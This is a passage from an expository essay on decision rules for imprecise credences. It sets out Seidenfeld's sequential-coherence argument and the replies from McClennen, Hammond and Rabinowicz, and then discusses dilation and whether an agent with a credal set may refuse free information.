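Both rules therefore often forbid tossing a coin to choose between permitted options. In the example, tossing a fair coin in whichever decision comes up is worth 0.45 at every probability, less than f and g. Pettigrew's earlier blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, reports a larger test in which the credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.4, every menu has three options with whole-number payoffs, and all such menus are equally likely. At every probability in the set, an agent that picks at random from the options E-admissibility or maximality permits does worse in expectation than one that maximises expected utility at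 0.35.

One objection is that these rules are for ordinary decisions, not for choosing strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that a choice among strategies has the same form as an ordinary choice among gambles, and that the rules' supporters present them as fully general. This reply is convincing against Γ-maximin. The result for the two permissive rules is milder, because an agent that coordinates its choices can follow either rule and also the strategy that rule recommends.

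To coordinate its choices, though, the agent must select one probability function from its credal set and use it in every decision. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this differs from the view that evidence permits several exact probabilities and each person may adopt one. The agent could reply that it uses the function only to keep its choices consistent and doesn't believe the probabilities. But over any one range of decisions, it would act just like someone who did. Levi held that an agent with indeterminate probabilities has no obligation to make all its choices fit a single function, and the test gives some reason to doubt that claim whenever the agent plans ahead.

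### The rules compared

The table lists the conditions that each rule violates on at least some menus. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Mixtures axiom to argue against maximality.

| Rule | Permits from f, g and h | Permits from f and h | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | f, g, h | f, h | Ordering, Mixtures |
| E-admissibility | f, g | f, h | Ordering, gamma |
| Γ-maximin | h | h | Independence, Mixtures |
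| Interval dominance | f, g, h | f, h | Ordering, Independence, Mixtures |
| Levi's two-stage rule | f, g | h | Ordering, Independence, alpha, gamma, Mixtures |
| Smallest maximum regret | h | f | Ordering, alpha, gamma, Mixtures |
| Graded rule, limit below 0.4 | f, g | f, h | Ordering, gamma, Mixtures |
| Graded rule, limit 0.4 | f, g, h | f, h | Ordering, gamma, Mixtures |

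## Seidenfeld's argument about sequential decisions

Every rule in the table above gives up Ordering, Independence or both. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues that an agent that keeps Ordering and gives up Independence makes incoherent choices over time, and that an agent that gives up Ordering in the way Levi proposes avoids this. The journal printed replies from Edward McClennen, a philosopher who would give up Independence, and Peter Hammond, an economist who would give up neither. The *Editors' Note* limits Seidenfeld's claim to "one specific proposal" for doing without Ordering, which leaves open whether the argument also covers maximality.

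### Two responses to Allais

The dispute began with choices that violate expected utility theory. In a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people first choose between 1 million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, and most take the chance of 5 million.

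Let X be a certain 1 million, and let Y be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. In each of Allais's two choices, the agent picks between an 11% chance of X and an 11% chance of Y. The other 89% brings 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the agent picks. Independence therefore requires the agent to favour X in both choices or Y in both.

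Seidenfeld opens his paper with the familiar response of giving up Independence. An agent can then rank all lotteries and still prefer X to Y but prefer an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of X.

The alternative is to give up Ordering. Give 5 million a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0 and 1 million a utility of v. In each of Allais's choices, the million is better exactly when v is above 10/11 (about 0.91). An agent whose utility set contains every v from 0.85 to 0.95 has no preference in either choice. Both maximality and E-admissibility allow it to take the certain million in the first and the chance of 5 million in the second. They also allow the opposite pair of choices, so they don't explain why so many people choose as they do.

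### The argument and its tree

Seidenfeld compares the two responses in decision trees, which set out an agent's choices and the chance events between them in order. His argument runs as follows:

1. The agent should plan by backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last choice points, then at the ones before them, and counts a plan as available only if it would be willing to carry out every later step.
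2. The agent's preferences between options stay the same as it moves through the tree.
3. Replacing an option at a later choice point with one that the agent is indifferent to should not change which earlier options are permissible.
4. An agent that keeps Ordering and violates Independence breaks the requirement in step 3 in some tree.
5. An agent that follows Levi's theory does not.
6. So an agent that has to give up one of the two axioms should give up Ordering.

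An agent that meets the requirement in step 3 is sequentially coherent. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's Swedish article *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995) illustrates a violation of the requirement with a variant of Seidenfeld's tree. The agent has the common preferences in Allais's puzzle. It moves up or down, and then an event with a probability of 0.11 either occurs or doesn't. Moving down costs a small fee, say 10 dollars.

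| First move | Choice if the event occurs | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X or Y | nothing |
| Down | Y or nothing, less the fee | nothing, less the fee |

If the agent moves up and the event occurs, it will take X, so moving up amounts to an 11% chance of 1 million. If it moves down and the event occurs, it will take Y, so moving down amounts to a 10% chance of 5 million, less the fee. The agent prefers the second prospect, so it moves down.

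The agent's first move changes if we replace Y in the lower branch with the sum of money that the agent considers exactly as good as Y. Rabinowicz suggests six or seven hundred thousand dollars. Moving down then amounts to an 11% chance of that sum, less the fee, which is worse than an 11% chance of 1 million, so the agent moves up.

The problem does not depend on these particular amounts. Since the agent prefers X to Y, the sum equivalent to Y must be less than a million. An 11% chance of that sum is therefore worse than an 11% chance of X, which is worse than an 11% chance of Y. By Ordering, an 11% chance of the sum is worse than an 11% chance of Y, although the sum and Y are equally good on their own. The argument assumes only that the agent prefers more money to less and that some sum is exactly as good to it as Y.

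Γ-maximin, which keeps Ordering and gives up Independence, has the same problem in the running example. Suppose the agent can take h, worth 0.4, or pass. If it passes, it tosses a fair coin unrelated to the states. On tails it gets g. On heads it chooses between f and a sure payment of 0.1, and would choose f. Passing is therefore worth 0.5 at every probability, so the agent passes. Now replace f with a sure payment of 0.25, which Γ-maximin ranks equal to f because f is worth 0.25 in the worst case.

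| Options on heads | Agent's choice on heads | Lowest value of passing | Value of h | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f or 0.1 | f | 0.5 | 0.4 | pass |
| 0.25 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | take h |

The agent has a reason to treat the two trees differently, because f on heads offsets the risk in g on tails and a sure payment doesn't. But after heads it has f alone, which it considers no better than 0.25.

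### Foresight and resolve

In Rabinowicz's tree, the Allais agent would most like to move up and then take Y without paying the fee. Backward induction excludes this plan because the agent knows that it would take X when the time came. An agent without this foresight can do worse. Rabinowicz describes another tree in which moving up leads to the same choice between X and Y, but moving down gives X plus 10 dollars if the event occurs and 10 dollars if it doesn't. The agent moves up, intending to take Y, but then takes X if the event occurs. Whether or not the event occurs, the agent ends up with 10 dollars less than if it had moved down.

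Foresight prevents this loss, but it leads the agent to pay for having fewer options. In Rabinowicz's first tree, the agent pays the fee to move to a branch where it can't take X. It could argue that the cheaper plan was never really available, because it would not have carried that plan out. But whatever happens, the agent will at some point regret having moved down. Rabinowicz calls this embarrassing, though perhaps something one can live with, and notes that Seidenfeld's objection to such an agent has a different basis.

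McClennen would let the agent carry out the cheaper plan. On his view, called resolute choice, the agent can adopt the best plan at the start and then adjust its preferences to fit it, taking Y because that is what it decided to do. Rabinowicz prefers a mixed approach that allows both foresight and some adjustment of preferences to the plan.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes the resulting stalemate. Seidenfeld thinks the agent with foresight is not irrational to forgo a plan it can't carry out, while McClennen thinks the agent can carry out the plan and would be irrational to forgo it. The paper traces the dispute to a question about the agent's ends. If the agent values facing certain odds for their own sake, its behaviour in the tree can't be shown to be irrational. If it cares only about outcomes, it can avoid the behaviour without changing its preferences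 between lotteries.

Resolve doesn't make the agent sequentially coherent, however. A resolute Allais agent moves up in Rabinowicz's tree and takes Y. If we replace Y in the upper branch with its equivalent in money, the best remaining plan is to move down and take Y there, so the agent's first move changes. Resolve makes no difference to the Γ-maximin agent, since nothing tempts it to abandon its plan. McClennen therefore has to reject the requirement in step 3 as well.

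Hammond's objection starts instead from the principle that "acts are valued by their consequences", as quoted in Levi's (2012) *Consequentialism and sequential choice*. He infers that an agent should act at each later point on its preferences among the options there, and that its choices should also match the complete plan it would have chosen at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only agents that maximise expected utility can always do both. Hammond's (2022) *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* continues this approach for all finite decision trees.

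Maximality and E-admissibility also fail this standard. Suppose an agent can take f plus 0.01 at once, or pass and then choose between f and g. Both rules allow it to pass, since passing and then taking g is a permissible plan. They then allow it to take f, although neither rule would permit the plan of passing and then taking f at the start. Seidenfeld therefore can't use Hammond's standard to defend Levi. He needs a weaker requirement that Levi's theory can meet, and step 3 supplies one.

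Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument but builds a related one in the style of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. She adds that some philosophers doubt the importance of sure losses, and that Seidenfeld's argument is relevant to them because it distinguishes theories that relax Independence from those that relax Ordering.

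### Swapping equals at a choice point

McClennen also argues that the requirement in step 3 begs the question. The Allais agent prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of the equivalent sum, so it already refuses to treat equally good options as interchangeable within a lottery, which is what violating Independence means. Seidenfeld asks it to treat them as interchangeable after a choice point, and it is hard to see why an agent that rejects the first kind of substitution should accept the second.

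In *Rejoinder*, Seidenfeld (1988) tries to derive the requirement from Ordering, backward induction and stable preferences, all of which his opponent accepts. To apply the proof to the running example, suppose that on heads the agent can choose between f and 0.25, and that the alternative to passing is a sure payment of 0.2.

1. The agent is indifferent between f and 0.25, so on heads it may take either.
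2. The plans "pass, then take f" and "pass, then take 0.25" differ only on heads, so both are permissible at the start, and the payment of 0.2 is not.
3. By Ordering, the agent is indifferent between two plans that are permissible on the same menu.
4. By Ordering again, whenever both plans are on a menu, either both are permissible or neither is. Swapping one for the other therefore changes nothing.

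Rabinowicz thinks the second step is a mistake. Passing and then taking f is worth 0.5, while passing and then taking 0.25 may be worth as little as 0.25. At the start, Γ-maximin permits only the plan to pass and then take f, even though the agent will have no preference between f and 0.25 once the coin has landed heads.

Whether he is right depends on what the agent expects to do when two options are tied. If it expects to keep to its plan unless it has a reason not to, both plans are available, and the agent prefers the one with f. If it expects to pick at random, it can't rely on carrying out either plan, so neither is available and the second step fails again. The lowest value of passing is then 0.375.

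A third possibility is to count a plan as available if the agent might carry it out, and to value it by what the agent can expect after starting on it. Both plans are then worth 0.375, and the second step holds. But the value of each plan now depends on what else the agent could do on heads. Removing 0.25 from the menu raises the value of passing to 0.5, while removing f lowers it to 0.25. If the alternative to passing were a payment of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the agent would pass in the first case but not in the second. A single ranking of plans for every menu is therefore no longer plausible, so Rabinowicz rejects the proof's use of Ordering.

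Seidenfeld answered in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000) that his proof applies only to agents with stable preferences. He considers rules for breaking ties and argues that an agent of the kind Rabinowicz describes must change its preference between the two options at certain choice points. His point seems to be that, in the running example, an agent that always takes f on heads because it planned to is no longer indifferent between f and 0.25. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), Rabinowicz tries to answer the objection by clarifying what stable preferences are.

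Adding a bonus of 0.01 to the payment of 0.25 on heads helps separate the two views. If the agent is still indifferent between f and 0.25, it will take 0.26 and abandon its plan. If it takes f anyway, its preferences have changed. An agent can therefore have stable preferences and still keep to its plan when the tie is exact, which is all Rabinowicz needs to refute the proof. But this position is awkward to defend, because a slightly larger later payment can change the agent's first move. If the alternative to passing is h, the agent passes when the later payment is 0.25 and refuses when it is 0.26.

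Steele also thinks the argument depends mainly on how to model future choices between indifferent branches. Once this is clear, she finds the argument much more persuasive than its critics do, though she also considers how someone could resist its conclusion. Her assessment seems fair. The proof doesn't work as Seidenfeld stated it, but to escape it an agent must break ties in a way that serves its earlier plans and explain why that isn't a preference.

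### Why Levi's theory passes

E-admissibility avoids the problem because an agent that follows it is indifferent between two options only if they have the same expected utility at every probability in its credal set. The act f and a sure 0.25 have the same expected utility only when the probability of state 1 is 0.25. At every other probability in the set f is better, so the agent is not indifferent between them. No sure payment is equivalent to f, because f's expected utility varies with the probability and a sure payment's doesn't. An agent that gives up Ordering can therefore lack the money equivalents that the Allais tree depended on.

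The agent is still indifferent between f and some other options. One is an act that pays 1.5 or 0.5 in state 1, and 0.5 or −0.5 in state 2, depending in each case on the toss of a second fair coin. Its expected utility is p for every p, the same as f's. If this act replaces f when the first coin lands heads, the expected utility of passing stays at 0.5, and the agent still passes.

The general proof starts from the fact that, on any member of the set, a plan's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of the options it leads to, weighted by their chances. Replacing an option with one that has the same expected utility on every member therefore changes neither the expected utility of any plan nor what the agent may choose at the later point. Since E-admissibility depends only on these expected utilities, the agent's permissible first moves stay the same. The dispute about ties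 does not arise, because the two plans in Seidenfeld's proof would have equal expected utility on every member, whichever option the agent expected to take.

Levi's usual theory also has a second stage, in which the agent chooses the most secure of the E-admissible options. Steele says that Levi's theory relaxes "at least ordering", and the words "at least" are needed because the second stage can also violate Independence. When f and 0.25 are the only options, both are E-admissible and both are worth 0.25 in the worst case, so the two-stage rule permits either. If we add 0.01 to one of them, the rule requires that one. The agent therefore behaves as if it were indifferent when choosing between only these two.

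Levi's full theory also fails the test in the tree above. With f on heads, the agent passes, since passing is worth 0.5. With 0.25 on heads, taking h and passing are both E-admissible, and the agent takes h because it is more secure. If an agent's indifferences can be inferred from its choices between pairs of options, Levi's full theory is no more sequentially coherent than Γ-maximin.

A defender of Levi can reply that two options are indifferent only if every menu containing both permits both or forbids both. When g is added to the menu, the two-stage rule permits f and g but not 0.25, which is no longer best at any probability, so f and 0.25 aren't indifferent. Γ-maximin still fails, because it compares options only by their lowest expected utilities and so treats f and 0.25 alike on every menu. The reply defends Levi's theory against the tree example, but it requires accepting that choices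 between two options don't reveal whether they are indifferent. E-admissibility without the second stage doesn't need the reply, because it permits only f plus 0.01 when the alternative is 0.25, and either option when 0.25 has the bonus instead.

### Maximality passes for the same reason

The proof for E-admissibility applies unchanged to maximality. Maximality also depends only on the expected utility of each option under each member of the set, and swapping options between which the agent is indifferent does not change these expected utilities. Agents using either rule are indifferent between the same options.

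Maximality also satisfies Independence in the sense relevant here. If X has higher expected utility than Y on every member, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion shrinks the difference on each member but never reverses it. If X and Y have equal expected utility on every member, so do the mixtures. Maximality fails the Mixtures axiom, but that axiom concerns coin tosses that are not on the menu, and Seidenfeld's requirement in step 3 does not involve such tosses.

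Interval dominance shows that a rule can give up Ordering and still fail Seidenfeld's requirement. It compares options only by their highest and lowest expected utilities, so it treats f and g alike on every menu. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.6 or pass, in which case heads offers a choice between f and 0.1, and tails gives g. Passing is worth exactly 0.5, so the rule excludes it. If g replaces f on heads, passing is worth the same as g, which may be as high as 0.75, and the rule permits it. Interval dominance gives up both Ordering and Independence, while maximality and E-admissibility keep Independence and satisfy the requirement, so the requirement detects the loss of Independence.

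Maximality and E-admissibility both violate a stricter requirement, on which the agent must also treat unranked options as interchangeable, so that requirement cannot separate them. Suppose the agent can take h or pass, and passing brings f on heads and g on tails. Passing is then worth 0.5, and both rules exclude h. If g replaces f on heads, passing amounts to g, and both rules permit h. The replacement changes whether the agent may take h, even though the agent has no preference between f and g.

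This stricter requirement is unreasonable, because an agent that can't rank f and g has no grounds for thinking that they are interchangeable in a larger plan, where one offsets the risk in g and the other repeats it. But supporters of Γ-maximin can say something similar about f and 0.25. The only reply is that their agent, unlike Levi's, ranks the two options as exactly equal. So the argument gives a reason to prefer incomplete preferences to complete ones that violate Independence, but its strength depends on how much weight one gives to exact ties.

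An agent that follows E-admissibility can therefore make the choices in Allais's puzzle without its first move ever depending on a swap between equally good options. But maximality does equally well, and it permits h, so the argument does not show that a permissible option must be best on some member of the set. It couldn't have shown this, because it compares rules by how they respond to exchanges that leave every expected utility unchanged, and the two rules disagree about h before any exchange. Seidenfeld's objections to maximality come instead from the Mixtures axiom and from cases in which an agent sees a coin land before it chooses.

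## Learning something before choosing

If an agent has a single probability function, free information never lowers its expected utility. An agent with a credal set has no such guarantee, and may even pay to avoid seeing how a coin lands before it chooses.

### Why free information helps with one probability

I. J. Good proved the result for a single probability function in 1967. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain his proof with a table. Each row is an option, each column is something the agent might learn, and each cell gives the option's expected utility once the agent has learned it. An agent that chooses without learning must pick one row, and gets the average of its cells, weighted by the probabilities of the columns. An agent that learns first can pick the best cell in each column. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the things it might learn, then:

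Σ p(E_k) · max E_p(X | E_k) ≥ max Σ p(E_k) · E_p(X | E_k)

The sums run over the columns and the maximums over the options. The left side can't be lower than the right, because an agent that learns first can still choose the option it would have chosen without learning.

Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent draws a marble from the left urn, which holds 8 black and 2 white marbles, or from the right urn, which holds 2 black and 8 white. A bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the agent doesn't know which urn it is drawing from, it values the bet at 1 and takes it. If it learns the urn first, it values the bet at 2.2 for the left urn and −0.2 for the right, so it bets only when the urn is the left one. Learning first therefore raises the expected value of its choice from 1 to 1.1.

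The theorem requires the information to be free, meaning that learning it does not change what the outcomes are worth. For example, information about who the murderer is would not be free for someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express*, because it would make reading the book worth less to them. The agent must also update by conditionalisation, which means replacing the probability of each state with its probability given what the agent has learned. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that is unsure whether it will update in this way can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

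Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes another exception, in which someone who receives evidence cannot tell exactly what that evidence is. A clock has one hand, which is equally likely to point to any of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. A glance shows only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two beside it. The viewer may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong. Without a glance, both bets are worth −0.1, so the viewer declines them. But if the hand is at 2, a glance leaves positions 1, 2 and 3 open, so the viewer bets on odd and loses. The same happens at every position, so the free glance guarantees a loss of 0.6.

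Free information can therefore do harm even when probabilities are exact. In the following examples, the agent sees clearly how a coin lands and conditionalises every function in its credal set on the result, so any harm comes from the credal set or the choice rule.

### How a fair coin can widen a probability

Let m be the option of getting f if a fair coin lands heads and g if it lands tails. Before the toss, m has a 0.5 chance of paying 1, whatever the probability p of state 1. If the coin lands heads, m becomes f, which pays 1 with probability p, and p may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If it lands tails, m becomes g, which pays 1 with probability 1 − p, which has the same range. The agent therefore knows before the toss that its exact probability that m pays 1 will widen to this range, whichever way the coin lands. Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman analysed this effect,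 called dilation, in 1993.

The coin toss gives no information about the states, so the probability of state 1 ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 both before and after the toss. But the agent does lose the balance between f and g.

Seidenfeld's 2007 tutorial presents dilation in a small decision tree. The agent can take 0 now, or watch the coin land and then choose between m and h. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit h once the coin has landed, as the discussion of randomising showed, while Γ-maximin requires it.

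This agent has not given anything up to avoid information. Watching the coin is better than taking 0, whatever the agent does next, because f, g and h are all worth at least 0.25. To test whether an agent would rather stay ignorant, one also has to offer it the mixture before the toss.

### Seidenfeld's 2004 tree

A 2004 paper by Seidenfeld comparing Γ-maximin with E-admissibility contains such a tree. It uses m and the reverse mixture n, which gives g on heads and f on tails. The agent can buy either mixture now for 0.40, or watch the coin for free and then either buy one of the mixtures for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05.

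| Option | Value if p = 0.25 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy m or n before the toss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy m after heads | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Buy n after heads | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After tails, m and n change places.

A Γ-maximin agent works backwards from the later choice. Once the coin has landed, either mixture may be worth as little as −0.10, so the agent will take 0.05 instead. Watching the coin is therefore worth 0.05 to the agent. Buying now is worth 0.10 under every probability function in the credal set, so the agent buys now.

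This costs the agent 0.05 for certain. It could have got the same bet for less by watching the coin and then buying m for 0.35 however the coin landed. It refuses to watch the coin because it foresees that it would not go through with the purchase.

E-admissibility does not allow the agent to take the 0.05, because at least one of the mixtures is worth 0.15 or more after the toss, whatever p is. Seidenfeld concludes that E-admissibility requires the agent to watch the coin, because under every probability in the credal set, watching and choosing well has an expected value of at least 0.15, while buying now has an expected value of only 0.10.

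### What maximality permits in this tree

The verdict for maximality is a new calculation on Seidenfeld's tree, not a result from his paper. After either outcome of the toss, the menu is the running example with 0.35 subtracted from every payoff. The two mixtures become f and g, each less 0.35, and the sure 0.05 is h less 0.35. Each mixture has an expected value of −0.10 under some probability in the set, so neither is unanimously preferred to the sure 0.05. Maximality therefore permits the sure payment, just as it permits h in the running example.

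In the tree, the agent should have bought m for 0.40 before the toss. Every member of its credal set ranked that above watching the coin and then taking the sure payment, which leaves the agent with 0.05. So a defender of maximality can't say here, as they could about h in the running example, that nobody can name an act the agent should have taken instead. The defender can still answer that after heads the agent can no longer buy m at even odds. That explains how the agent ended up with 0.05, but it gives the agent no reason to be content with a rule that allowed it to start with 0.10 on offer and finish with half as much.

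The loss is in expectation. An agent that buys m before the toss ends with either 0.60 or −0.40, and if it ends with −0.40, it would have done better with the sure 0.05.

E-admissibility rules out this sequence. An agent that follows the rule and watches the coin must buy one of the mixtures after the toss, and it will end with f, g, m or n at a price of 0.35. Each of these is worth more than 0.10 on at least some members of the set. In this tree, then, Levi's requirement that a permissible option be best on some member keeps the agent from a result that was worse on every member at the start.

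### Who makes the later choice

Seidenfeld's stronger claim, that E-admissibility requires the agent to watch the coin, depends on how one values the agent's later choice. Under the member of the set with p at 0.25, watching has an expected value of 0.40 if the agent then takes g. But E-admissibility also permits f, which has an expected value of −0.10 after the price. The claim therefore assumes that the agent will make the later choice using the same probability that justifies watching the coin.

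Bradley and Steele deny that the agent can assume this. If we picture the credal set as a committee, each member would like to learn more if it were making the later decision alone. But the whole committee will make that decision, and a member can't tell how a disagreement will end. They compare the agent with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he won't control his actions when he hears the sirens. They make the same objection to some of Seidenfeld's remarks in the 2004 paper, but not to its main results.

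Their alternative gives each first move a set of expected utilities on each member, one for each course of action that the rule would later permit. One move beats another on a member only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Under maximality, a move is impermissible if a single rival beats it on every member. Under their version of E-admissibility, a move is permissible if there is at least one member on which no rival beats it.

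Applied to Seidenfeld's tree, these definitions change the verdict. The table gives the main courses open to an agent that watches the coin.

| What the agent does after the toss | Value if p = 0.25 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.75 | Permitted by E-admissibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes f whichever way the coin lands | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | yes |
| Takes g whichever way the coin lands | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 | yes |
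| Buys the same mixture either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes |
| Takes 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |

When p is 0.25, watching the coin may be worth −0.10, 0.15 or 0.40 to an agent that follows E-admissibility. Buying now is worth 0.10, which is more than the lowest of these values, so the agent may buy now. The same is true for any p below 0.45 or above 0.55. E-admissibility then permits the agent to refuse the free look and pay 0.40 for a mixture it could have had for 0.35. Maximality permits both refusing and watching.

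Seidenfeld's verdict holds again if the agent expects to choose between f and g at even odds after the toss, because watching is then worth 0.15 on every member. Even an agent that follows maximality and expects to pick at random from all three options should watch, since the average is about 0.117. It should buy now only if it thinks there is a more than even chance that it will take the 0.05, assuming it is otherwise equally likely to take f or g. Whether either rule requires the free look thus depends on how the agent expects to pick among options it cannot rank, which neither rule settles. E-admissibility's ban on taking the 0.05 afterwards doesn't depend on this, and it is the part of the contrast between the rules that remains.

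### The tree with one mixture removed

Even that part can fail when the tree changes. Seidenfeld also considers a version without n, in which the agent can either buy m now for 0.40, or watch the coin and then choose between buying m for 0.35 and taking 0.05.

After heads, the agent chooses between f at a price of 0.35 and a sure 0.05. The two rules must agree because there are only two options. Both permit the sure payment, since it is better if p is below 0.40. After tails, both permit it because it is better if p is above 0.60. An agent that follows E-admissibility may therefore watch the coin, take 0.05 whichever way it lands, and finish with less than the 0.10 that buying m at the start would have given in expectation under every member of its set. The same result counted against maximality in the larger tree.

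So E-admissibility protects the agent only when n is also available, although an agent that wants m has no use for n. This is the failure of gamma again, but here it reflects less well on E-admissibility. Anyone who rejects maximality because of the larger tree has to explain why the result in the smaller one is acceptable, and the only explanation Levi's principle provides is that 0.05 is now best on some member. But 0.05 is best after heads only on members below 0.40, and after tails only on members above 0.60, so taking it both times is not best on any member.

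The tree therefore shows a fault in both rules when an agent applies them afresh at each step. Each choice can be best under some probability in the set while the pair of choices is best under none. E-admissibility requires that a single probability support a choice against all its rivals at one moment, but not that the same probability support the next choice.

### Breaking ties without losing the value of information

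Levi's own theory adds a second test, security, for choosing among E-admissible options. In the smaller tree this test makes things worse. After the toss, m may be worth as little as −0.10, so the agent must take 0.05 instead. Knowing this, it must refuse to watch the coin, as a Γ-maximin agent does. Under E-admissibility alone, the agent could watch and then buy m.

Result 3.3 in Seidenfeld's paper, by contrast, uses a tie-breaking test that restores the value of information. The problem in the decision tree arises because later choices are based on different probabilities, so a test that bases them on the same probabilities will remove it. For example, the agent could select one probability function from its credal set and use it whenever the rule permits more than one option.

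Suppose the agent selects 0.5. Then f is worth 0.15 after heads and g is worth 0.15 after tails, so the agent buys m either way. Watching is therefore worth 0.15 on every member of the set, more than the 0.10 from buying now, so the agent watches. If it selects 0.25 instead, it takes 0.05 after heads and buys m after tails. At 0.25 this is worth 0.225, which is also more than 0.10. Good's theorem guarantees a result of this kind for any probability the agent selects, because an agent that settles all its choices with one probability function acts like an expected utility maximiser.

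An option is E-admissible if it is best at one or more members of the set. Watching is best at 0.25, so it is E-admissible, even though its expected value at 0.75 is −0.025 for an agent that settles its choices by 0.25.

This repair works equally well for maximality. Whatever is best at the selected probability is E-admissible, and therefore maximal, so the tie-breaker gives the same choices under either rule. It also has the drawback that Pettigrew and his co-authors noticed in their test of strategies: over the whole tree, the agent behaves like someone with an exact probability.

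### Whether an agent may refuse free evidence

Bradley and Steele present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, a rational agent may have a credal set, and every plausible rule for credal sets allows such payments. They keep the last two and weaken the first, so that a rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it.

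Their example uses the two urns with less information. Each urn holds 10 marbles, and 10 of the 20 are black, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. The same bet gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white, so its expected value is 1 before the agent learns which urn the marble comes from. Once the agent knows the urn, the chance of black dilates from one half to anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet can be anything from −1 to 3. A Γ-maximin agent will decline the bet after learning the urn, so it will pay any price below 1 to choose beforehand.

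They prove that maximality, which they call the non-dominated-set rule, never has this consequence. The proof takes any member of the credal set and proceeds as follows:

1. Whatever the agent learns, the option that is then best on this member is maximal, so the agent may take it.
2. One possible value of learning, on this member, is therefore the value it would have if this member made every later choice.
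3. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of not learning.
4. So not learning never beats learning on any member, and learning is always permissible.

The same holds for E-admissibility, since an option that is best on some member after learning is E-admissible too.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to. On the member that gives probability 1 to the left urn being all black, learning may be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on whether the agent bets after each urn. Since the lowest of these is −0.5 and betting without learning is worth 1, maximality permits the agent to pay up to 1.5 to stay ignorant. This permission seems harmful, because an agent that paid 1.4 and then bet would have an expected utility of −0.4 on every member, when it could have learned the urn for nothing and declined to bet.

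The theorem also assumes that the agent assigns no probabilities to its later choice. The bet is worth 1 on average, so if the agent expects to bet half the time after learning, learning is worth 0.5 on every member. Paying a fee of 0.2 to choose in ignorance is worth 0.8, so paying is better on every member. Maximality therefore does require paying to avoid free evidence if the agent picks at random among unranked options and knows that it does. Refusing to put odds on one's own future picks is reasonable in some cases, but a person who has noticed that she usually settles such choices by a coin toss can hardly refuse.

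Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule does better, because the alternative to giving up Ordering is giving up Independence, which leads to required payments. Γ-maximin, for example, prefers h to f but prefers an even mixture of f and g to an even mixture of h and g. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent g on tails and a choice between f and h on heads. If the agent sees heads before choosing, it will take h. Before the toss, it will therefore pay up to 0.175, the difference between the worst cases of the two mixtures, to commit itself to f without seeing the coin. At worst, agents that follow maximality or E-admissibility cannot rank the options after the toss, and whether they then lose anything depends on how they pick.

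Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to what it is trying to predict, because ignoring it avoids dilation. In Seidenfeld's tree, ignoring the coin would mean watching it and buying m for 0.35 anyway. The agent would then end up 0.05 better off in every outcome than if it had refused to watch, so it has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the coin. But an agent that has seen heads and still treats m as an even chance is acting on a probability it no longer has, and it needs some reason to do that.

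Ye argues that the only thing evidence always does is make more plans available. Someone without a weather forecast can either bring an umbrella or leave it, and someone with a forecast can also make the decision depend on it. More informative evidence therefore gives an agent every plan that less informative evidence would, and perhaps others. This means more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to carry out whichever available plan was best in advance. The argument makes no assumption about Independence, so it also applies to Γ-maximin.

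*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) distinguishes two quantities that analysts might report. The first is the range of values the information would have for agents who each hold one of the exact probabilities in the credal set. The second is the information's value under a particular decision rule, applied to complete policies for responding to whatever the agent learns.

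The running example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the agent can learn the state before choosing among f, g and h, and so always get 1. With an exact probability p, the information is worth 1 minus the larger of p and 1 − p, which is between 0.25 and 0.5 over the credal set. Under Γ-maximin it is worth 0.6, because without it the agent would have taken h, which pays 0.4. As Iskandar observes, the value under Γ-maximin can be higher than the value under every probability in the credal set. If the agent could toss a coin between f and g, the value would fall to 0.5, because the agent could then expect 0.5 without the information.

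Under Γ-maximin applied to complete policies, the free look in Seidenfeld's tree does not have negative value, because the policy of buying m however the coin lands is worth 0.15 under every probability function in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility return a set of permissible policies, and Iskandar notes that giving the information a single value requires a further convention for selecting among them.

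After heads, a Γ-maximin agent that carries out such a policy by buying m for 0.35 acts against its preference for the sure 0.05. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit buying m whichever way the coin lands, in either version of the tree. An agent that follows either rule can therefore look at the coin, keep to its plan and finish with the 0.15 without acting against its preferences.

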